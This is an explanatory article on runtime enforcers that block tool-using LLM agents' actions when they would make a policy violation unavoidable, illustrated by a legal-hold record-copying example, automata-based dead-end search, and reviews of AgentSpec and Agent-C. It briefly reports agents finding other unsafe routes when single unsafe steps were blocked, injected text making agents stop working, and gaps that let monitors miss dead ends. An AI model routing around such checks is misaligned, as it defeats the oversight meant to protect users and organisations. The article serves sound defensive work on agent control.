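# Blocking Agent Actions That Can Only Lead to a Policy Violation

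## Action sequences that can no longer end within policy

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by issuing actions, mostly calls to software tools, and reading their results. An organisation that lets an agent book travel, pay refunds or handle records will usually set a policy, which is a set of rules about what must and must not happen during a run. Some actions break a rule as soon as they execute, while others break no rule themselves but leave the agent unable to finish the run without breaking one. The methods for catching such actions in advance come largely from runtime verification, a branch of computer science in which a monitor checks a running system's behaviour against a formal specification. In 2026 several research groups applied those methods to tool-using agents.

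### The agent loop and the enforcer

A control program called the harness runs the agent in a loop, which Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Sapien*, a paper on a policy engine from Google. At each step, the harness gives the language model the task and the history of tool calls and results, and the model outputs either the next call or a signal that the task is complete. The harness executes the call, adds the result to the history and starts again. A trace is the complete sequence of actions and outside events in one run. Outside events, such as a customer cancelling an order, change the state of the run, but nobody on the agent's side can prevent them.

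The enforcer checks each action after the agent proposes it and before it runs. In *ActGov* (2026), for example, the policy check returns "allow" or "deny", and the tool runs only on "allow". A refusal does not have to end the run. Sapien, for example, returns the reason for the refusal to the agent, which can then propose something else.

An enforcer of this kind works only if every tool call passes through it, and it cannot affect an agent that makes no calls. If injected text persuades an agent to stop working, Sapien has no call to refuse, so Tiffany and colleagues claim safety for their system but not liveness (the property that required things eventually happen). To prevent an agent from stopping with duties unfinished, the enforcer must also control when the run ends. In *MENTOR*, by Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), the agent ends the run with a tool call named "done", which the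 enforcer refuses while a duty remains open, up to a preset limit on the number of calls.

### Rules that depend on history

Suppose a user asks an agent to refund whoever sent them money last week. Tiffany and colleagues use this request to show why a list of permitted tools is too coarse, because the agent needs the payment tool and the list would let it send any amount to any account. The agent learns the right recipient and amount only by reading the transaction history, so the rule for the payment has to refer back to that earlier step. *LEANGUARD* (2026) makes the broader point that many policies cannot be expressed over the current state alone. Yet most defences that ship with agents still test one call or one prompt at a time, according to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026).

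History-dependent rules can be prohibitions or obligations, and the travel manual that Anand and colleagues use as their running example has both. It prohibits the agent from booking anything before checking the distance, and from booking a flight on a route shorter than 500 km. A breach of either prohibition happens at an identifiable step. The manual's task also carries an obligation, since the requested booking must succeed before the run ends. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) point out that an unfinished run can't breach this kind of obligation, because the required action may still come later. Their system therefore checks such obligations again when the session ends.

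### Prefixes, completions and dead ends

A policy divides all possible traces into a set P of allowed traces and a set of disallowed ones. The part of a trace that has happened so far is a prefix, u. A completion, v, is a sequence of further actions and events that takes the run to its end, and uv is the whole trace. A prefix u is bad if uv is outside P for every completion v.

The definition goes back to Kupferman and Vardi, and *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) restates their version for systems that run forever. Agent sessions stop, so completions here are finite. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) also works with finite runs and sorts prefixes into four states. A rule is currently satisfied or currently violated if some continuation would reverse the verdict, and permanently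 satisfied or permanently violated if none would. A current violation can be routine. For example, the travel agent's booking duty is currently violated from the first step until the booking succeeds. A bad prefix puts the policy as a whole in permanent violation. Nothing that happens afterwards can repair it, because any way of completing the longer prefix within policy would also complete the shorter one within policy.

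Winkler and colleagues give a numerical example in which a variable x must rise at every step and must equal 2 at some point. A run that starts with 0 and 1 can still succeed, but one that starts with 0 and 3 cannot, even though x has risen as required and no deadline for reaching 2 has passed. Such a prefix is a dead end, meaning a bad prefix in which no prohibition has been broken and no deadline has passed. Every other bad prefix already contains a violation.

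### Copying a record under a legal hold

Consider an agent that may copy a record to a shared folder and may purge the copy. Two rules apply.

- Rule 1: the agent must purge every copy before the session ends.
- Rule 2: the agent must not purge anything once the legal department has put the record on hold.

The hold is an outside event, and we assume that once placed, it lasts for the rest of the session. The table shows several short runs.

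| Run so far | Rule 1 (purge copies) | Rule 2 (no purge under hold) | Can the run still end within policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| copy | open | not in force | yes: purge, then end |
| hold | nothing to purge | in force, intact | yes: end without copying |
| hold, copy | open | in force, intact | no: dead end |
| copy, hold | open | in force, intact | no: dead end |
| hold, copy, purge | met | broken | no: violation |
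| hold, copy, end | broken | in force, intact | no: violation |

The dead end arises only when both rules apply. After a hold and a copy, Rule 1 requires a purge and Rule 2 forbids one. Under Rule 1 alone, the agent could still bring any unfinished run within policy by purging later. Under Rule 2 alone, the only bad prefixes are those in which the agent has already purged under a hold.

The same structure appears in research on business processes. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) models a registration procedure in which anyone who pays must later receive a ticket, and a ticket and a cancellation cannot both occur. In one run, a customer pays, accepts the regulations and then cancels. Monitors that each check one rule do not change state at the cancellation, because the ticket is still owed and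 none has been issued yet. A monitor that checks all the rules together moves to permanent violation immediately. The paper calls this a conflict, which it defines as a prefix that permanently violates two rules together but neither alone. The monitor for the ticket rule reports a failure only when the run has ended without a ticket.

Whether a prefix is bad also depends on what the policy requires. After a hold, the record-copying agent can still comply by ending the session without making the copy, though this leaves the user's task undone. If the policy also required the agent to deliver the copy, as the travel manual requires it to deliver a booking, then a hold that arrived before the agent had done anything would make a violation unavoidable, and no refusal could prevent it.

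### Refusing the violation or the step before it

The traditional execution monitor halts a run at the first action that violates the policy. If an enforcer applies that idea to the record-copying agent and also controls when the session ends, it allows the agent to make a copy after a hold, because the copy breaks neither rule. It then refuses the purge under Rule 2 and the end of the session under Rule 1. Each refusal is correct, but the agent has nothing left to do. It may propose the same two actions repeatedly until a timeout or a human closes the session with the copy still in the folder. Anand and colleagues saw agents repeat proposals in this way under enforcers that blocked calls without indicating how to proceed.

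An enforcer that looks ahead refuses the copy instead. Anand and colleagues mark a call as unsafe if it violates a requirement immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable. Similarly, Sapien's rule permits a call only if the history plus that call is a valid prefix of some sequence that the policy admits. An implementation can easily fall short of this definition. Xiao and colleagues check each rule separately at run time so that they can report which rule caused a refusal, and an enforcer built that way would allow the copy. They also test in advance whether all the rules in a library can hold together. That test would not detect the problem either, because a session in which the agent copies nothing satisfies both rules.

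People want to stop the agent earlier because it may still have a compliant way to finish the task. Tool calls can have effects that no later call undoes, and *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that checks before execution can raise task success by preventing silent damage to stored data that would have made the task unrecoverable. In simulations of planning agents, *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that an enforcer cut violations from 77% to zero and that 80.5% of the refused episodes recovered to a compliant delivery. Recovery was possible wherever a valid alternative existed. Those figures cover refusals in general, so they support leaving an alternative open more than any particular way of looking ahead. Refusing single bad steps can also achieve very little. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi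 and colleagues, 2026) describes one study of customer-service-style tasks in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. The survey cautions that nobody has yet replicated the study.

### Three claims about what lies ahead

"This action leads to a violation" can mean that no completion of the run is allowed, that an allowed completion exists but the agent cannot guarantee it, or that an allowed completion is unlikely. Each meaning implies a different blocking rule, and the rules differ in how often they refuse an action after which the run would have finished within policy (over-blocking).

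A bad prefix is a sequence of actions that has no allowed completion. The record-copying agent reaches one when it copies after a hold. Whether a prefix is bad depends only on the rules and what has happened so far, not on how careful the agent is or how often the legal department intervenes. The enforcer refuses an action exactly when the resulting prefix would be bad, so it cannot over-block, because no run it stops could have finished within policy.

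That guarantee holds only for the rules as someone formalised them and the facts as the enforcer recorded them. An enforcer that has wrongly recorded a hold will refuse harmless copies, even if its reasoning is valid. The formal rules are less reliable than the recorded facts. Anand and colleagues use language models to translate manuals into logic and state that the procedure does not guarantee correctness. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

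**An allowed completion exists, but the agent cannot guarantee it.** Suppose there is no hold yet and the agent proposes a copy. The sequence copy, purge, end is allowed, so the prefix after the copy is not bad. But the legal department may place a hold between the copy and the purge, and the run is then in a dead end even though the agent has done nothing since the copy. Whether the agent can guarantee an allowed ending therefore depends on which events it controls. Xiao and colleagues separate the facts that the agent's own actions decide from those that its environment decides, such as tool results, user input and permissions. A legal hold is in the second group.

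The corresponding enforcer allows an action only if the agent could then guarantee finishing within policy, whatever the environment does. The usual model is a game in which the agent picks a call, the environment picks its outcome, and the agent wins if the finished trace is allowed. Anand and colleagues build such a game from the manual, but their overview describes a safe call as one after which a compliant complete trace "still exists". Read literally, that is the weaker condition, and the first copy meets it because a compliant trace exists, even though the agent cannot ensure that one results.

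An enforcer that requires securability can block too much. If a hold can arrive at any moment, the enforcer refuses every copy of every record, even in sessions where no hold would have come. How much it over-blocks depends on what its model assumes the environment can do. If the legal department can place holds only between sessions, an agent that starts a session without a hold can guarantee the purge, so the same enforcer allows the copy.

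**An allowed completion is unlikely.** Here the enforcer estimates the probability that the run will end in a violation, given the prefix and the proposed action, and refuses the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Xiao and colleagues mention one such system, ProbGuard, which estimates future risk from a learned model of the agent and intervenes when the risk reaches a set level. The estimate depends on how the agent tends to behave, not only on which actions are available. If the harness lets an agent end its sessions freely, and the agent has left its copies unpurged in half of its past runs, making a copy is risky even though the agent could purge it at any time.

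This rule blocks some actions that would not have led to a violation, even when the risk estimates are accurate. With a threshold of 30%, the enforcer always blocks an action whose true risk is just above 30%, though such an action would turn out fine about seven times in ten. Inaccurate estimates add further errors, making the enforcer block some actions whose true risk is below the threshold and allow some whose true risk is above it.

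A dead end meets all three descriptions, because if no allowed completion exists, the agent cannot guarantee a compliant ending and the probability of one is zero. Each of the other two descriptions can apply without the other. If holds arrive in the middle of one session in ten thousand, an agent that always purges promptly cannot guarantee a compliant ending but will almost certainly reach one. If holds never arrive mid-session, an agent can guarantee a compliant ending by purging, but a careless agent may still usually fail to purge. When a copy is proposed before any hold, an enforcer that blocks only bad prefixes allows it in both cases. An enforcer that requires the agent to be able to guarantee compliance blocks the copy in the case of rare holds and allows it in the case of the careless agent, while one that goes by probability allows it in the first case and blocks it in the second.

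## Finding dead ends in the rules themselves

An enforcer that blocks only bad prefixes doesn't need to model the agent or predict outside events. If the rules are simple enough, an engineer can find every dead end before the agent starts. Many policies have no dead ends, and for those, checking the next action is enough to catch every violation.

### Which policies have dead ends

If a policy consists only of prohibitions and the agent may end the session at any time, the bad prefixes are exactly those that already contain a violation. Any other prefix has at least one allowed completion, because the agent can end the session immediately, which adds no forbidden action.

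*LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from purchasing. Staff may close an order at most once, and nobody may cancel an order after it closes. In one run, staff close the order, take an extra payment and close the order again. A monitor can report a permanent violation only at the second closing, because the run could have stopped after the payment.

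The argument fails if the agent is not free to stop. The rule "Do not end the session while a copy exists" is worded as a prohibition, but it works as an obligation because it can leave the agent unable to stop without a violation.

Obligations make dead ends possible, though many, such as the duty to purge every copy, don't create any on their own. An obligation with a deadline can create one by itself. Suppose the agent must obtain two approvals within its first three calls, and each call can obtain at most one. If the first two calls obtain no approval, the agent can no longer meet the obligation, even though the deadline has not passed.

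More often, an obligation conflicts with another rule. De Giacomo and colleagues list eleven rule patterns for business processes, such as "b must follow a" and "a and b must not both occur". None has a dead end on its own, so any dead end in a policy built from these patterns comes from how they combine. An unfinished run can never permanently violate some of the patterns, and it can permanently violate the others only by taking a step that the pattern forbids.

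The user's task can also create dead ends, if the enforcer treats the task as a requirement. Under the rule "never send an email outside the company after reading a secret file", reading the file is not a dead end, because the agent can still finish within policy by sending no outside email. If the policy also requires an email to a client, reading the file becomes a dead end unless the agent has already sent that email. If the email has to summarise the file, the agent must read the file first, so no trace meets all the requirements. The empty prefix is then already bad, and a strict enforcer would refuse every action.

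An engineer can separate these cases by running the analysis twice, once on the policy alone and once with the task goal added. The enforcer should refuse any step that is bad under the policy alone. If a step is bad only with the goal added, the agent can still comply by giving up the task, so a warning or a question to the user may be more useful than a refusal.

### Searching backwards from the allowed endings

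To find dead ends mechanically, the engineer first writes the rules in a temporal logic, which is a logic with operators for order in time. The version for runs that end is LTLf, linear temporal logic on finite traces. It has an operator G for "at every step from now on" and an operator F for "at some step from now on". With → for "if … then" and ¬ for "not", the rules of the record-copying agent are:

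- Rule 1: G(copy → F purge), so a purge must follow every copy.
- Rule 2: G(hold → ¬F purge), so no purge may follow a hold.

A compiler then turns all the rules, joined by "and", into a finite automaton. This is a set of states, some of them accepting, with a transition for each action and each outside event. A trace is allowed exactly when it leads from the initial state to an accepting one. De Giacomo and colleagues give an algorithm for the translation, and a standard conversion makes the automaton deterministic, so each prefix leads to exactly one state.

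The search starts from the accepting states and repeatedly adds every state that has a transition into the set collected so far, until there are no more to add. The engineer marks the remaining states, which cannot reach an accepting state. During a run, the enforcer tracks the current state, looks up where the proposed action would lead, and refuses the action if that state is marked.

The method is exact because all prefixes that lead to the same state have the same allowed completions. De Giacomo and colleagues use this construction in a proof, making every state accepting if some path leads from it to an accepting state. The altered automaton then recognises exactly the prefixes that have an allowed completion. The search must also count the original accepting states, even those with no outgoing transitions, because a completion may be empty.

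The search crosses each transition at most once, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the automaton. The search is finished before deployment, and during the run the enforcer needs only one table lookup per action.

### The record-copying agent in six states

We treat "end" as an action, so the policy needs six states. Four describe an open session, with the hold on or off and a copy present or absent. The other two are "ended within policy" and "violated". We assume that one purge removes every copy, and that any purge call under a hold breaks Rule 2. The table shows where each event leads from each open state.

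| State | copy | purge | hold arrives | end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hold off, copy absent | hold off, copy present | no change | hold on, copy absent | ended within policy |
| hold off, copy present | no change | hold off, copy absent | hold on, copy present | violated |
| hold on, copy absent | hold on, copy present | violated | no change | ended within policy |
| hold on, copy present | no change | violated | no change | violated |

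No event leads out of "ended within policy" or "violated".

The search begins with "ended within policy", the only accepting state. Both states without a copy lead there through "end", so the search adds them. In the next round it adds "hold off, copy present", because a purge in that state leads to "hold off, copy absent". The round after that adds nothing. The search never reaches "hold on, copy present", because every event in that state either leaves it unchanged or leads to "violated".

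That leaves two marked states, "violated" and "hold on, copy present". In the second of these no rule has yet failed, so it is the dead end. The enforcer's complete list of refusals consists of the agent's actions that lead from an unmarked state to a marked one:

- copying while the hold is on
- purging while the hold is on
- ending the session while a copy is present

Only the first refusal goes beyond a check for immediate violations. The table also shows a hold arriving after the copy, which no refusal can prevent. If holds could be lifted, "hold on, copy present" would no longer be a dead end.

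An automaton built from the rules alone contains no information about tools or surroundings. It treats a purge as available whenever no rule forbids one, even if the storage system is down, so the enforcer may allow a step that leaves the agent with no practical way to comply. In *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019) similarly warn that by the time a monitor detects a coming violation, a physical system may already be unable to comply. Their enforcer therefore combines a bad-prefix monitor with a simulation of the system. It tests each proposed control input before applying it, and switches to a simpler backup controller if it cannot confirm a route back to safe operation.

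### What a monitor can report during a run

Much of the theory behind this search concerns systems that run forever. For these systems, Kupferman and Vardi define a good prefix, the counterpart of a bad prefix, as one after which every infinite continuation satisfies the rule. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) explains that Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart built a three-verdict logic on these definitions. A monitor using this logic reports "true" after a good prefix, "false" after a bad prefix and "inconclusive" otherwise. Once it has reported true or false, no later event can change the verdict.

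*Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes how to build such a monitor. A compiler produces one automaton for the rule and another for its negation. In each, it finds the states from which an accepted infinite run exists, as the backward search does for finite runs. It makes those states accepting, converts both automata to deterministic ones and runs them side by side. The monitor reports "false" once the rule's automaton shows that no continuation can satisfy the rule, and "true" once the negation's automaton shows that no continuation can violate it.

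The three verdicts work badly for obligations. Amjad and colleagues give the example of a rule that every request must eventually receive an acknowledgement. Any finite prefix could continue in a way that satisfies or breaks this rule, so the monitor reports "inconclusive" forever. Rule 1 has the same form, with copies in place of requests and purges in place of acknowledgements. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart later split the inconclusive verdict into "presumably true" and "presumably false", according to whether the rule would hold if the run stopped at that point. Amjad and colleagues consider the split ad hoc for systems that do not stop. If a light alternates between on and off, the verdict on "the light is on infinitely often" depends only on the last observation.

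This objection has little force for agents, because their sessions end. The enforcer must check whether the run would comply if it ended now to decide whether to let the agent finish. De Giacomo and colleagues use the finite-trace version, which has the four verdicts described earlier (currently or permanently satisfied, currently or permanently violated). The enforcer should decide how to handle a proposed tool call based on the whole policy's verdict for the state the call would produce.

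| Verdict on the resulting state | Record-copying states | Allow the tool call? | Could the agent then end the session? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently satisfied | copy absent, hold on or off | yes | yes |
| Currently violated | copy present, hold off | yes | no, it must purge first |
| Permanently violated | copy present, hold on; violated | no | not within policy |

"Permanently satisfied" does not appear because the agent could still break a rule at any point in an open session.

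*What can You Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, 2010) contrasts two kinds of enforcer. Schneider's security automata halt a program when it departs from the policy, while the edit automata of Ligatti and colleagues can hold back an action and insert it later. An edit automaton could hold back the copy until the agent proposes the purge, and then release both. The trace would comply with the policy, but the method suits tool calls poorly because an agent often needs the result of one call before it can choose the next.

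### Why the rules have to go into one automaton

Like the registration procedure in the previous section, the record-copying agent needs a joint monitor for all its rules. De Giacomo and colleagues call the benefit early detection, meaning that the monitor reports violations that have not yet appeared in the trace but are already unavoidable.

Let pref(L) be the set of prefixes that can be completed into a trace in L, and let L₁ and L₂ be the sets of traces that satisfy Rule 1 and Rule 2. Separate monitors check whether a prefix is in pref(L₁) ∩ pref(L₂), but the policy requires it to be in pref(L₁ ∩ L₂), which can be smaller. For example, the prefix "hold, copy" can be completed to satisfy each rule separately, but no completion satisfies both.

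The verdicts on separate rules are not always enough to work out the verdict on their combination. Amjad and colleagues show this with the formulas "a occurs eventually" and "a is absent eventually". Before the run starts, the verdict on each is inconclusive, but at least one of them is certain to be true. If the two formulas are instead about unrelated events, b and c, each verdict is still inconclusive, and so is the verdict on "one or the other". The separate verdicts are the same in both cases, so no rule for combining them can give the right answer in both. An enforcer therefore has to combine the rules before it computes the verdict. It can also run the individual monitors alongside the joint one to help explain a refusal.

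A similar problem affects monitors that rewrite formulas instead of building an automaton. This technique, called formula progression, replaces the policy after each event with a formula for what the rest of the run must satisfy. After a hold and a copy, the remaining formula includes both "F purge" and "G ¬purge". These contradict each other, but a simplifier that treats them as unrelated statements will not detect the contradiction. The monitor would keep the contradictory formula until the agent purged or the session ended. Amjad and colleagues note that progression matches the three-valued verdicts only if the simplifier reduces every contradiction to "false" and every tautology to "true", which is slow. An engineer who adopts a progression-based monitor should therefore check how thorough its simplifier is.

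### What the check costs

Checking whether a rule can still hold is harder than checking whether a recorded trace satisfies it. *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (Bauer, Küster and Vegliach, 2013) cites an algorithm that checks a recorded trace in time proportional to the trace length multiplied by the formula size. The paper proves that recognising a bad prefix, which is a partial trace that no continuation can bring into compliance, is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those solvable with memory polynomial in the input size, and every known algorithm for them takes exponential time in the worst case.

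The proof links bad prefixes to satisfiability, the question of whether any trace satisfies a formula. A prefix u is bad for a formula φ exactly when no trace satisfies a formula meaning "the run begins with u and satisfies φ", so a satisfiability test can detect bad prefixes. Conversely, φ is satisfiable exactly when a one-step prefix is not bad for "φ holds from the next step on". A fast test for bad prefixes would therefore also give a fast test for satisfiability, which is PSPACE-complete. Bauer and colleagues prove this for infinite runs, and De Giacomo and colleagues report the same complexity for satisfiability on finite traces.

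Compiling an automaton in advance moves this computation to before the run but does not eliminate it. The first automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, and making it deterministic can increase its size exponentially again. Chen and colleagues report the same two increases for the three-valued monitor. These are worst cases, and the automaton for the record-copying policy needs only six states.

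In practice, the number of objects may be a bigger problem than the length of the rules. If the agent handles ten records, each with its own hold and its own copy, a single automaton for all of them has 4¹⁰ (1,048,576) open-session states. If no rule connects the records, ten instances of the six-state automaton are enough. The agent can deal with unconnected records in any order before it ends the session, so the run is in a dead end exactly when at least one record is.

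This shortcut fails when a rule connects the records. If the policy allows at most five purges per session and each purge removes the copy of one record, having copies of six records is a dead end that none of the ten automata would detect. The enforcer would need another component that compares the number of unpurged copies with the number of purges left.

Monitoring tools commonly keep a separate monitor object for each combination of values, and Chen and colleagues attribute much of the overhead to the number of these objects. They propose discarding an object once it can no longer reach a definite verdict. An engineer looking for dead ends should apply this test only to the joint policy. Rule 1 never reaches a definite verdict by itself, so a tool that checked each rule separately could discard its monitor object, and the analysis would miss the dead end.

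### When the rules refer to data

Many agent rules refer to values that nobody can list in advance. "Refund only an account that has paid" applies to any account, and "purge every file you copied" applies to any file. Rules like these need quantifiers, such as "for every file x". Bauer and colleagues study a temporal logic with quantifiers, developed for monitoring Android apps, and show that recognising bad prefixes in it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every policy and every prefix. Checking whether a run has already broken a rule is often still decidable if the rules meet certain restrictions. A next-step check may therefore work on a policy for which no complete dead-end check exists.

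The logic as a whole is undecidable, but an individual policy may still be easy to analyse. When it isn't, an engineer has several options.

One option is to accept an incomplete check. Bauer and colleagues build a monitor that is sound but incomplete, so its verdicts are correct but it sometimes gives none. Used as an enforcer, it would never over-block but would miss some dead ends. Bauer and colleagues also restrict quantifiers to values that appear in the trace, so the monitor does not have to test unseen values. This excludes some policies, such as one that applies to every phone number missing from a contact list.

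An engineer can replace values with yes-or-no facts, such as whether a recipient is outside the company or whether a refund matches the original payment. Ordinary code can compute these facts, and an automaton can work with the answers. The engineer has to choose the facts carefully. If they leave out a limit on total refunds, the automaton will include completions that the real policy forbids, and the enforcer will miss dead ends. If they treat two recipients as one, the automaton may show a conflict that doesn't exist, and the enforcer will block actions it should allow.

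**The enforcer can use one automaton per value.** It creates a six-state automaton when the agent first touches each record. As with the ten records, this finds every dead end only if no rule connects the values.

A solver that works on the rules during the run may also not finish in time, so the engineer has to decide in advance whether the enforcer will then allow or refuse the action. Refusing catches more dead ends but also blocks some harmless actions. With any of these methods, the enforcer should still check each action for immediate violations and check open duties when the agent asks to finish. Those checks catch violations that the dead-end analysis missed, though by then it may be too late for the agent to comply.

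### What AgentSpec and Agent-C check

Dantas and colleagues surveyed 38 studies and concluded that runtime monitoring for agents provides guarantees only over single steps or short horizons. They rank enforcement over whole plans among the most important open problems. The rule engines AgentSpec and Agent-C illustrate what the available checks do in practice.

An AgentSpec rule names a trigger, a set of conditions and a response. In an example from *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. When an action triggers a rule, the engine checks the conditions against the current state and the planned action, and applies the response if all of them are true. It checks the next step without searching for possible completions, so it will not discover a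 dead end that nobody has written down.

This is enough for many of the hazards in its evaluation. One robot task is to fill a mug with water and pour it over a laptop. AgentSpec lets the robot find the mug, fill it, pick it up and find the laptop, then stops it before it pours. The robot doesn't have to finish the task, so stopping is an allowed completion. With AgentSpec on, the agent completed no hazardous tasks in any of the ten categories Wang and colleagues tested, while its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.

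Obligations need more care because stopping an agent can leave one unmet. One of AgentSpec's responses stops the agent by replacing its planned action with a finish action (Wang et al.). If an unrelated rule triggers this response while the record-copying agent has an unpurged copy, the enforcer causes a breach of Rule 1. An engineer could reduce this risk by using AgentSpec's end-of-task trigger to check for unmet obligations, or by choosing a response that purges the copy first.

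AgentSpec can still enforce the result of a backward search if the engineer runs the search in advance and translates each refusal into a rule. For the record-copying agent, the important rule has "copy" as its trigger and "the hold is on" as its condition. The engine then blocks the dead end with an ordinary next-step check, because the search has already worked out the consequences. The engineer has to repeat the search and update the rules whenever the policy changes.

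*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which uses a solver during the run. Agent-C translates the rules, the trace so far and the proposed call into a single formula. It then runs an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a formula over data such as numbers and strings can be true. If the formula can be true, the call goes ahead. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and has the language model generate another. The rule language can express obligations, for example that an agent must close a file after opening it.

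This test finds dead ends only if the formula leaves later calls open. The solver then checks whether the calls so far can be completed in a way that satisfies all the rules, and it rejects a copy made under a hold. If the formula describes only the calls made so far, the solver cannot detect the conflict. An engineer can check this by loading the two record-copying rules, placing a hold and proposing a copy.

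Agent-C also runs a check when the language model produces text instead of a tool call, which signals the end of the session. If ending the session would break a rule, Agent-C terminates the run with an error status to show that some required calls may be missing, but it does not make the agent complete them.

The published results do not show whether Agent-C handles dead ends. Kamath and colleagues report that compliance on retail and airline customer-service tasks rose from 77.4% to 100% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% with GPT-5. The share of tasks completed successfully within policy also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% with GPT-5. But the two policies they work through in detail are prohibitions. The agent must not open order details before identifying the customer, or send a refund anywhere except the original payment method or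 an existing gift card. If the agent may stop at any time, rules like these have no dead ends, so checking only the next step is enough to enforce them perfectly.

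## Adding knowledge of what the agent and its surroundings can do

The backward search treats every event in the automaton as possible at any time, but engineers often know more about when events happen. For example, they might know that the legal department places holds only in office hours, or that the harness deletes temporary files whenever a session closes. They can write such facts into a second automaton, called a model, which accepts only the traces that can occur. If M is the set of those traces and P is the set of allowed traces, a prefix u is bad under the model when no completion v puts uv in both M and P.

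Extra knowledge makes M smaller, which leaves fewer ways to complete a prefix. It can therefore turn an acceptable prefix into a bad one but never the reverse, so an enforcer that blocks bad prefixes refuses more actions. Extra knowledge can also reduce blocking, because some enforcers hold an action back until compliance is certain, and a smaller M makes it certain sooner.

### Holds that the legal department can lift

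Suppose we change Rule 2 so that it forbids purging only while a hold is on, and the legal department can lift holds. The six-state automaton gains one event, "hold lifted", which leads from "hold on, copy present" to "hold off, copy present", and likewise between the two states without a copy. The backward search now reaches "hold on, copy present", because a lift followed by a purge and an end leads from there to an allowed ending. This leaves "violated" as the only marked state, so the enforcer lets the agent copy under a hold.

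Now suppose the legal department lifts holds only in an overnight batch, and no session runs overnight. The rules are the same, but a hold can't be lifted during a session. The model needs two states, "no hold" and "hold on", with no event leading from "hold on" back to "no hold". The engineer combines this model with the policy automaton, so that each state of the result is a pair, and runs the same backward search on the pairs. Nothing now leads from "hold on, copy present" to an allowed ending, so that state is a dead end again.

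The useful facts are often about time. Suppose every hold lasts at least 30 minutes and the harness closes each session after 60. If an agent copies under a hold that began in minute 10, it can still avoid a violation, because the hold may be lifted from minute 40 onwards. If the hold began in minute 40, the same copy can only lead to a violation, because the hold can't be lifted before minute 70, after the session has closed. Timed automata, which add clocks to the states, can express such facts.

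### Earlier verdicts from assumptions

In *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024), Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues build monitors that use timed automata in this way. They call the model an assumption. The monitor considers every trace that fits both the assumption and the events observed so far. It reports "satisfied" if all of them satisfy the property, "violated" if none does, and "unknown" if only some do. If no trace fits, it reports "out-of-model", which means the assumption was wrong.

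In one experiment by Cimatti and colleagues, the monitor assumes that ten events occur in a fixed order with 50 to 100 time units between neighbours. The tenth must come within 675 units of the first. After the seventh event, the three remaining gaps take between 150 and 300 units in total. The run is therefore certain to miss the deadline if the seventh event came more than 525 units after the first, and certain to meet it if the seventh came within 375 units. In 1,000 random runs, the monitor reached a definite verdict before the tenth event in 522 cases (263 "satisfied" and 259 "violated"). Without the assumption, it did so in only 33 cases, all "violated", because it had to wait for the deadline to pass. Every run was generated from the assumption, so the experiment measures the benefit of a correct model and leaves the effect of a wrong one untested.

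A monitor can also use a model to infer events it can't observe. In another of their examples, a conveyor belt's processing step takes 8 to 10 time units normally and 7 to 9 when the belt has a fault. The monitor observes only when the belt starts, stops and moves, and records each time only to within two units. It combines constraints from successive steps until no fault-free explanation is left. In 1,000 simulated runs with a faulty belt, it detected the fault at the second observation in 93 runs, and the slowest detection took 77 observations. An enforcer without access to the legal department's records could similarly try to infer a hold, for example from a storage system that has stopped accepting edits to a record.

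How early a warning can come depends on the model and on what the monitor observes. In *Predictability of Event Occurrences in Timed Systems*, Cassez and Grastien (2013) let a monitor predict an event only if it is bound to occur in every future that fits the observations. In their example, a system produces either a, c and then a fault, or a hidden event followed by a and then a series of b's. After a, the monitor can't predict the fault, because the harmless branch is still possible. It can predict the fault after c, but the fault is then the next event. If the engineer adds timing to the model, the monitor can rule out the harmless branch when no b occurs within the first two time units, so the warning can come before c. Cassez and Grastien also show how to compute the longest warning time that a model allows, so an engineer can check before deployment whether a monitor would warn early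 enough to be useful.

### Letting actions through sooner

An enforcer that stores actions, as an edit automaton can, delays them until the stored sequence complies with the policy. *Predictive Runtime Enforcement* (Pinisetty, Preoteasa and colleagues, 2016) uses a model to shorten these delays. Its enforcer sits between a system that emits events and one that receives them. It can store events and release them later, but it can't insert, drop or reorder them.

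The longer journal version, *Predictive runtime enforcement* (Pinisetty, Preoteasa and colleagues, 2017), explains how waiting can cause a deadlock. For example, a policy may require an acknowledgement after every request. An enforcer without a model holds the request until an acknowledgement arrives, but the receiving application sends one only after it gets the request, so both wait forever. If the enforcer has a model in which this application acknowledges every request it receives, it can release the request immediately.

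Let E(u) be what the enforcer has released after receiving the sequence u. Pinisetty and colleagues set four conditions:

- Soundness: if u is in M and E(u) is not empty, then E(u) is in P.
- Transparency: E(u) is always a prefix of u, and if u is in P, then E(u) = u.
- Monotonicity: if the input grows, the output can only grow, because the enforcer can't take back what it has released.
- Urgency: if every v with uv in M has a prefix v′ with uv′ in P, then E(u) = u.

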